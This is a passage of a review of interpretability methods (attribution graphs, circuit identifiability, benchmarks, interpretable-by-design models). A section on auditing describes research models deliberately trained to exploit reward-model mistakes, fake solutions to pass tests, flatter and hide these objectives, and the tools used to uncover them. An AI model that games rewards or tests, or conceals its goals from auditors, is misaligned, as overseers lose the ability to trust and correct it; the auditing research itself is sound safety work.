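The same gap appears with multiple-choice questions. When Claude chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that is active after "(B)" and not to anything about the war. The researchers later found features that mark the correct option, but they could only guess at the full mechanism. This is a problem for research on simulated participants, since many surveys use lettered options. A graph for a pension form might trace "join" to the letter beside it and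 miss everything that happened before.

The traced pathway also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity mattered. In Claude, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude invents a fact about someone, researchers need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features. They found out by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". But this requires guessing which prompts to compare, and the method was meant to avoid guesses.

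A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, before running any experiments. In its summary of the work, Anthropic estimates a few hours of effort even for prompts of tens of words. It says that both the method and the way people interpret its results would have to improve before the method could handle the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of thought. An experiment with 600 simulated participants would need 600 graphs, or evidence that a few graphs represent the rest.

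### Back to neurons, and automatic labels

Outsiders could not repeat the work on a closed model such as Claude. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (Anthropic, 2025). Neuronpedia, which hosts a public viewer for the graphs, reports that researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

Some later work returned to the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that a circuit may involve few neurons even without a translation into features. A graph built from neurons does not need to imitate the feed-forward units, so it avoids the errors of that imitation. Some doubts about transcoders concern these errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, for example, reports that training can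 lead these transcoders to replace a pathway of several steps with a set of single steps that produce the same result.

Neurons have drawbacks too, since each one may still respond to several unrelated things. In 2025 tests by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure used, including how well a language model could interpret them. Even when a circuit has few neurons, it may be unclear what they represent.

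The other change reduces the hours of labelling. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the job to a language model, GPT-5 mini. It describes each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, this cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one.

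Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human-made ones by having a language model read a group's description and pick the group's member from ten features. With groups of similar size, the model succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups, 67% for the human-made groups and 22% for random groups. Because language models both wrote and judged the descriptions, the test measures whether a group is coherent to a language model, not whether its label is true.

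A better check used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, in which the intermediate step was a state or a country. The automatic method found a group for that step in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely and amplifying it made the answer more likely, so the label had picked out something the model used. In arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to recover the known structure, and automatic labelling would probably have missed the interesting structure in 36 + 59.

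Patel and colleagues also applied the method to 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had another language model rate how interesting the graphs were. They read the ten it selected and considered two worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and river-related features were active even though the text did not mention water. When allowed to continue, Gemma wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This kind of screening reduces the work of finding a pathway worth testing, but the pathway must still be tested.

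### Using features to form hypotheses about people

Features can also help researchers form ideas about people, as in a study by Movva and colleagues (2025) of news headlines and the engagement they received from readers. The usual way to study this would be to start with a concept, such as negativity, and measure whether negative headlines get more clicks. Movva and colleagues wanted the concepts to come out of the data. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how their method works:

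1. A sparse autoencoder converts the vector that represents each text into a short list of active features.
2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome, here engagement.
3. For each selected feature, a language model compares texts in which it is strongly active with texts in which it is inactive, and writes down the difference as a hypothesis.

The output is a statement of the form "headlines that mention X receive more engagement". *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody has thought to look for, stresses that such a statement is easy to check. A researcher can mark which headlines mention X and see whether they got more engagement. This check should expose an unreliable feature or a wrong label, so the method can tolerate the labelling problems that make attribution graphs hard to trust.

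The hypothesis is about people because the engagement figures came from people. The study did not use a model to simulate readers, and it does not claim that readers process headlines as a network does. The correlation may also have another cause, since headlines that mention a celebrity might do well because editors put them at the top of the page. Researchers can account for known influences when selecting features, but the safest test is an experiment that shows readers the same headline with and without the concept. Hullman and colleagues describe this use of features as still new in the behavioural sciences.

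In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori and Kay (2026) predicted brain recordings from sparse features instead of raw activations, so that each predictor had a possible label. They also added surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, as a separate predictor. The recordings came from eight people who listened to 200 sentences in a scanner.

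The method first reproduced earlier findings about brain areas that respond to processing difficulty and to abstract meaning. It then suggested that a previously uncharacterised group of locations responds to content about people. Surprisal alone predicted the signal in the frontal language areas relatively well, so word predictability may be enough to explain a match between those areas and a language model. The finding about people is a hypothesis that a new experiment could test, for example by playing listeners equally predictable sentences that differ only in whether they mention a person.

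## Whether the traced pathway is the right one

A pathway can pass an intervention test even though a different pathway would have passed it too. A small example is the logical function XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. At least two circuits compute it:

- **Circuit A** has an "either" unit, which is on if at least one input is 1, and a "both" unit, which is on if both are. It outputs 1 when "either" is on and "both" is off.
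- **Circuit B** has a "left only" unit and a "right only" unit. It outputs 1 when one of them is on.

| Inputs | A: "either" | A: "both" | B: "left only" | B: "right only" | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody could tell circuits A and B apart by their outputs alone. A researcher with access to the units could run a device on the inputs 1, 1 while setting one unit to the value it has on 0, 0. In circuit A, doing this to the "both" unit changes it from 1 to 0, which changes the output from 0 to 1. In circuit B, the "right only" unit is 0 for both pairs of inputs, so nothing changes.

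This is patching with a stricter standard, because the proposed circuit has to predict the exact output after each swap. Researchers call the swap an interchange intervention and report how often the prediction is correct:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\,H(b_i, c_i) = N(b_i, c_i)\,\right]$$

Here $N(b_i, c_i)$ is the network's output on input $b_i$ when one part of it takes the value it would have on input $c_i$, and $H(b_i, c_i)$ is the output of the proposed circuit after the corresponding swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

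The test separates A from B because the researcher knows which unit is which. In a trained network, researchers first have to find the parts that play the role of each unit, and this search can go wrong.

### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can test a search method on a network whose circuit they already know. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for ordinary language models, so researchers build networks for this purpose.

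Tracr, a compiler, can be used to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings are already known. A researcher writes a short program in a language called RASP, whose instructions correspond to things that attention and feed-forward units can do, and Tracr converts the program into weights. The researcher then knows what every part of the network does. But compiled weights look unlike those that training produces, so a method might succeed on them and fail on a real model. InterpBench, a collection of test networks, narrows this gap by using networks trained to carry out the same computation in the same components, with weights closer to those of ordinarily trained models.

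Tan and colleagues used 16 such cases to test methods that decide which connections belong to a circuit. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their own method, a network trained on other known circuits, had a median score of 0.946.

A score of about 0.95 may be less useful in practice than it sounds, because most connections lie outside the circuit. Suppose a network has 10,000 connections and the true circuit uses 200. A method with that score might pick out 85% of the true connections along with 10% of the others, which would give 170 true connections and 980 false ones. Tan and colleagues also limit their conclusions to these artificial networks.

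### A benchmark for tracing methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for comparing methods on ordinary models. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can find the circuit for a task, and the other tests whether it can find where a model represents a particular quantity. The tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

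In the circuit track, researchers keep a circuit and replace everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt. They then compute

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the contrasting one. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part replaced. A circuit that keeps the whole preference gets $f=1$. Mueller and colleagues measure this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report how far the curve lies from 1 on average. Lower is better, and randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7.

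The best method overall was a form of attribution patching. Patching every connection takes too long in a large model, so attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with a small change in each activation. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.01 on indirect objects and 0.22 on the harder set of school science questions.

Mueller and colleagues also included one network with a known circuit. On that network, the method that did best overall scored 0.71 on the ranking measure that Tan and colleagues used, and five other methods scored higher. Patching each connection exactly, one at a time, scored 0.28, worse than the random circuits' 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly because it used fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many. This is only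 one network, but the result suggests that the method that best preserves a model's behaviour may not be the best at recovering how the model produces it.

The other track uses interchange interventions. For example, a model that adds by carrying should represent a 1 to carry in 17 + 25 and none in 30 + 47. If researchers replace the carry representation in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows the percentage of swaps that worked as predicted in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

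| What the researchers swapped | Carry in addition | Position of the right option in multiple-choice questions | Country a city is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the quantity | 54 | 77 | 58 |
| Selected single entries of the activation vector | 47 | 66 | 53 |
| Selected features of a sparse autoencoder | 38 | 58 | 50 |
| The whole activation vector | 35 | 46 | 47 |

Distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in the top row, was consistently the best method. It trains on examples of what the swaps should do, which gives it an advantage over autoencoders trained without labels. But selected autoencoder features also did no better than raw entries of the activation vector. This is evidence against using autoencoders to locate a quantity that researchers can already name. It is less informative about whether autoencoders can find quantities that nobody has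 thought of, which is the main argument for using them.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the results for the carry may be poor because these models do not use one. This would fit the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds by combining an estimate of the total with the last digit, although Llama is a different model. The better results for multiple-choice questions are encouraging for surveys with lettered options, where attribution graphs could not show how the model picked an option.

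A later competition on the same benchmark improved the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects helped to find circuits, and that non-linear methods did substantially better at finding quantities. The gains from non-linear methods need careful controls, because a more flexible method has more ways to fit a quantity that the model does not use.

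### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can also plant a whole objective in a model, rather than just a circuit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues trained the chatbot on invented documents that described 52 mistakes reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. It began to exploit the other five too, along with new ones described in a prompt, so it had learned a general tendency to please reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

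The teams knew none of this. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the supposed mistakes and attribute to them an odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | 10 |
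| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Not found after more than 70 |

Team 1's only researcher typed in a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found an active autoencoder feature for mistakes by reward models. The training texts that activated this feature included the invented documents. Team 3 made the chatbot start its answers with fake private notes about what it should not mention. The notes mentioned reward models. The team was about to search the training data for that phrase when a search for an invented person's name led it to the documents.

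All three successful teams made the key discovery by finding the documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the data they received. None of them had to trace a pathway from a prompt to an answer. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning would have turned up the same documents as team 1's feature, though autoencoders did better with some other queries. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of access to training data than for the value of reading activations. Researchers who use a closed model have the same access as team 4. The task may also have been unrealistically easy for the other teams, since real training data may contain no text that spells out a model's bad habit.

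Four teams are too few for a comparison of methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model so that others could test methods on it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

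Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another language model to write many varied openings of texts for the target model to continue, and did not use the target's activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although in one set of runs they raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

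The agent was partly responsible for the low figures. In one case, an autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed to the planted habit of faking solutions to pass tests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. A better investigator might learn more from the same evidence, so the figures do not measure how much information the activations contain.

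### Rival circuits in tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation, a property called identifiability. They trained networks so small that the team could check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

Researchers removed parts of a tiny neural network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that computed XOR on their own. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 sets of labels that fitted each one. That gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

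The same neuron can fit several labels, depending on which activations a researcher counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. It is the "either" unit of circuit A if "on" means above 0.5, and the "both" unit if "on" means above 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that would pass the interchange test every time. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network, including perfect placements of both. So the test that distinguished circuits A and B can fail to do so when the researcher is free to choose which neurons stand for which unit.

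Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Language models learn a huge variety of tasks, which might help, but they are also far larger. Méloux and colleagues concede that their networks differ greatly from language models, but they ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

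### Rival circuits in GPT-2

It persisted in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the model for circuits that could do a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

For indirect objects, this produced one circuit of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both picked the right name every time but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Overlap was also low on other language tasks, ranging from 5% to 11%.

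They then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20, but 20 random circuits would almost never share even one. The 11 shared connections got more than 90% of the sentences right on their own, and three of them got 86.7%. So the circuits do seem to have a common core.

Chen and colleagues tested this by removing those three connections from the circuits they had found. Average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as guessing between two names. When they barred the search from using the three connections, it no longer found any circuit that got more than 80% of the sentences right. But the sentences come in two patterns, which differ in whether the person who receives the object is named first or second. When they searched for a circuit for each pattern separately, they found good ones without the three connections.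 Whether the core is essential depends on whether these sentences are counted as one task or two.

Testing connections one at a time would have missed the core. Removing any one of its three connections from the full model left the model at least 99.8% accurate, while removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

Other search methods were unstable too. One gave different circuits depending on the order in which it examined the attention heads in a layer, which should not matter. With another, changing only the names in the sentences changed the circuit.

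By trying enough combinations, a search of this kind might also find a circuit that works only when 96% of the model's connections are set to zero, which never happens in normal use. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are already present and active when the model runs normally. But the connections in a circuit can all be active without the model's answer depending on that particular combination. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of many valid ways the model can do the task, and do not reject circuit searches.

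### How researchers compare and score circuits

Part of the disagreement between circuits comes from choices researchers make after the search. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studied models that predict the next step of a logical proof written in the proof language Lean. It compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a version that had three quarters of its weights fixed at zero.

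When Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model, the two models appeared to share most of their circuit. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties the same way each time. For example, if 30 heads tied for first place in both models and the software took the ten with the lowest index numbers, it would pick the same ten in each model, while random picks would typically have only three or four in common. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

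Some of their findings were more robust. When they repeated the extraction, the relative sizes of circuits from models with different training histories came out in the same order. They also identified components that the model used for proofs combining several rules but not for proofs with one rule. Switching these off reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the simple ones. They recommend that researchers state which circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

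The usual faithfulness score, which compares a circuit's output probabilities with the full model's, can also rank circuits wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of equal-sized circuits that four common search methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the score gave the better ranking to the circuit that matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts.

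Some of these reversals may be harmless. If the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%, a circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has almost the same probabilities but the wrong answer, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has the right answer but a much worse score. Geng and colleagues acknowledge such cases, but they also found reversals too large to explain this way. In a task about comparing years, they counted an answer as right if the year was later than the one in the prompt, whatever the full model had answered. When they set the signals from outside the circuit to zero, the less accurate of two edited circuits got the better score in 53.4% of pairs. It was right 25.5 percentage points less often, on average.

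They attribute this to replacing signals from outside the circuit, which gives the parts inside inputs they would never get in the full model. Circuits that happen to cope with these inputs then score higher. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked the wrong way round, which corrected the ranking in 96. Because they selected these pairs, the result shows that the distortion matters but not how often it causes a wrong ranking. Geng and colleagues' own measure of a better circuit also replaces outside signals, using activations from other prompts, and it tests only which answers a circuit gives, not whether it reaches them in the same way as the model.

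### Controls with random weights

Some of the features researchers find in a trained model would also be present in an untrained one. A network with random weights still has a separate vector for the word "digital", so its activations at that word differ from those at other words. A sparse autoencoder could learn a feature that is active on "digital", and a researcher could correctly give it the same label as in a trained model, but the feature would reveal nothing about what a network learns in training. A "Texas" feature that is active on "Dallas" reflects a connection that a network has to learn, so there is no reason to expect one in a random network.

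To check whether a traced pathway reflects something the model learned, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same design and random weights. Only findings that go beyond those from the random network count as evidence of learning. This control is particularly useful for flexible search methods. If a search found a carry step for addition in a random network, which cannot add, finding one in a trained model would be very weak evidence that the model had learned it.

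An untrained network is a less useful control for circuits, because it cannot do the task and has no correct answers to explain. The usual control is a random circuit in the trained model, like those in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Barez and colleagues recommend that it contain as many components as the proposed circuit, since removing more components generally does more damage. But a random circuit is easy to outperform. Both of the GPT-2 circuits that shared only 96 connections would have passed this control, so it cannot show which of them the model uses.

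### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that several descriptions of a model may be true at once. If a model can reach 95 either by recalling the sum or by calculating it, a circuit for recall and a circuit for calculation are both correct partial descriptions. The low overlap between circuits in GPT-2 may partly reflect this redundancy. Descriptions at different levels, such as features and neurons, can also both be true.

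Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. They compare rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from inventing citations can use any circuit that lets them do so reliably.

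Neither reply covers every case. Circuits A and B are not partial descriptions of one mechanism, because the same pair of units cannot be "either" and "both" while also being "left only" and "right only". The two versions of mechanics agree on every prediction, whereas rival circuits that agree on one kind of prompt may disagree on others. An engineer who relied on the wrong circuit would find out only when it failed.

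Researchers who study models as subjects can reasonably be asked to rule out the rival explanations that would change their conclusion, but not every possible rival, since even the XOR network had more than 45,000. In the pension experiment, many circuits could carry out the pathway that treats a ticked box as advice. The psychologist need not know which one the model uses, but does need to know whether the model is only reproducing published findings about default options. The form with the printing fault could help to show this.

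### Five requirements for an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating work on a model's internals. The table sets the results so far against them.

| Dimension | What it asks | How current methods do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers change those parts of the model? | Partly. In Anthropic's attribution graphs, the rank correlation was 0.72. |
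| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Well for a choice between two answers, poorly for prompts in general. Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of those tried. |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and wordings? | Mostly not for the exact circuit. Some coarser findings, such as which circuits are larger, do survive. |
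| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Best of the five. Planned changes often alter answers as predicted, but scores depend on what replaces the rest of the model. |
| Human interpretability | Do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it? | Only experiments with people can show this. |

The specificity requirement is easy to overlook. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. Suppose a researcher edits the direction for "advice from the employer", and the share of simulated employees who join the pension falls by 20 percentage points. If the edit also changes answers about holiday dates by 15 points and about office temperature by 5, its specificity is 20/(20 + 15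 + 5) = 0.5. Half of the total effect is on questions where the employer's advice should be irrelevant, so the edit may be making the model more contrary in general.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. None of the five directly tests whether a rival explanation would do equally well. Checking stability comes closest, since repeating a search with new random seeds can turn up rivals, as it did in GPT-2. But a search that gives the same circuit every time may only be repeating the same arbitrary choice, like the software that always broke ties the same way.

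## Language models built to be interpretable

Researchers who trace circuits in GPT-2 or Llama are looking for structure that nobody designed, which may be one reason they find several versions of it. Rudin proposes instead to train models that people can follow. Her evidence came mostly from tabular data, but several groups have now trained language models under constraints meant to make them readable. The groups constrained different parts of the computation, and their models lost different amounts of ability.

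### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each entry stands for something a person has named, and the model's output depends only on that layer. Koh and colleagues introduced it for classification in 2020. In a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the entries might be "good acting" and "dull plot", and the verdict would depend on a weighted sum of them. If "good acting" has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, it adds 1.8 to the score for "positive", a contribution that can be calculated without an explanation method such as LIME.

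*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the design to language models. It trains individual neurons to stand for named concepts and puts a linear layer after them, and it covers text generation as well as classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. The design suits classification because someone can list the concepts that matter to a film review, whereas it is much harder to list those that might matter to the next word of any text.

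In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to build an interpretable model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. To get a list of concepts, they had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, a language model named the groups, and repeated merging left 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labelled each passage of the training text with these concepts.

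A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. Training therefore combines the model's estimates for single tokens into one estimate for the passage:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1-\prod_{t}(1-k_t)$$

Here $k_t$ is the estimated probability that token $t$ expresses the concept. Three tokens with estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it does not.

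Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, so it does not write one token after another. During training, the software hides random tokens behind a special mask token and the model learns to restore them. To write, it starts from a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident. Its layers of attention and feed-forward units are otherwise fairly ordinary. After the last layer, a concept module splits the vector $h$ at each position into three parts, and the score $\ell_y$ of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

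$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y=\hat{k}\cdot W_y+\hat{u}\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, adds up the learned vectors of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second, $\hat{u}$, does the same for about 101,000 more concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains, and $W_y$ is the list of weights that turns the vector into a score for $y$. Because the last step is only multiplication and addition, anyone can calculate how much each named concept added to the score.

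### When an attribution is faithful

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the attribution predicts what happens when someone intervenes:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change in the score caused by the intervention, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change the attribution predicts, and $\xi$ is the allowed error. The second is validity, meaning that training prepared the model for that kind of intervention.

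Suppose Steerling-8B answers the pension form with scores of 2.0 for "join" and 1.0 for "don't join", which gives "join" a probability of 73%. A concept for retirement planning contributes 1.2 of the 2.0 and nothing to the other answer. If a researcher removes the concept at the last step and changes nothing else, the score for "join" must fall to 0.8 and its probability to 45%. The drop in score exactly matches the concept's contribution, so $\xi = 0$.

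LIME fails the validity condition when it deletes words and runs a classifier on "not a film". A diffusion model is trained on text with masks in place of words, so masking a word removes it in a way that matches the model's training. This is an advantage over ordinary language models, which have no trained equivalent of a missing word. But Madsen and colleagues calculate a word's influence by moving in small steps from the mask's vector to the word's vector and adding up the effects. The points in between do not correspond to any token, so the model was not trained on them.

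After the main training run, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the activations of earlier layers. A language model scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2, both for expressing the concept and for quality. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but it damaged the writing, so its combined score was 1.02 against 1.16 for the prompt. Less common concepts were a particular problem, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers attribute these problems to the lack of such added vectors in training. When they included some in a further training stage, the combined score for steering rose to 1.15.

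So changing a concept in an unfamiliar way may not have a sensible effect, even if the model uses that concept in its own computation. The same doubt applies to many of the interventions on ordinary models described earlier, such as setting features to six times their usual activation.

### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder

The three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. The corrections in Anthropic's attribution graphs guarantee a match in the same way. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large residual would leave the explanation "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and they randomly dropped parts of the residual during training so that the model could not depend on it. They also tried removing it altogether, but the model lost so much ability that they put it back.

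In the finished base model, concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the scores, and the residual accounts for the rest. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 1 to a score, the unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1, the concepts' share would be 87.5%, but a person could put a name to only 12.5% of the score. Researchers could try to label the unnamed concepts afterwards, but they would face the same problems as in labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder.

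A name may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing it would change the scores exactly as predicted, yet a reader would misunderstand why. To check the names, they showed people lists of words typical of a concept. People rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by other people 3.50. But these words came from the training text, so the ratings show that the names suit the labelled passages, not that the model's vectors encode the same thing. To check the vectors, they had a language model rate how well each name matched the words that its vector makes more likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

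The biggest gap in interpretability is in the layers before the concept module. A researcher could see that a concept for retirement planning favoured "join", but not how those layers got from a ticked box to that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to have made the whole model understandable. In the pension experiment, a heavy contribution from a concept such as behavioural economics would still suggest that the model was recalling research on default options. If no such concept contributed, that would prove little, because the recall could have happened in the earlier layers or in the unnamed concepts.

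### What the concepts cost

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues compared it with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests) and on a partly different set of six after it.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
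|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of the other six models. After tuning, it is 26% below the average of the other five, which is harder to call competitive. All of these models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

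The comparison cannot show how much of the gap the concepts caused. The other models used more computing power and different data, and Madsen and colleagues admit to mistakes unrelated to concepts, such as including too little mathematics and code. Their better evidence comes from smaller models trained in matched pairs, with and without the concept module. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the module only slightly changed the rate at which models improved, and Madsen and colleagues saw no sign of a growing penalty. The module also makes up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, falling from 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. Making the last step readable may therefore reduce a large model's performance only slightly, provided that the residual is kept.

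### Models with most of their connections removed

OpenAI researchers constrained the whole computation instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

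The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while everything outside it was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another detects which mark opened it, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the quoted text. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

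Another circuit determines whether a list in code needs one closing bracket or, if it is nested inside another list, two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. This description predicts that the model will treat a long nested list as a flat one, because the average falls as the list grows. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. When Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on long lists, it did start to leave out the second bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

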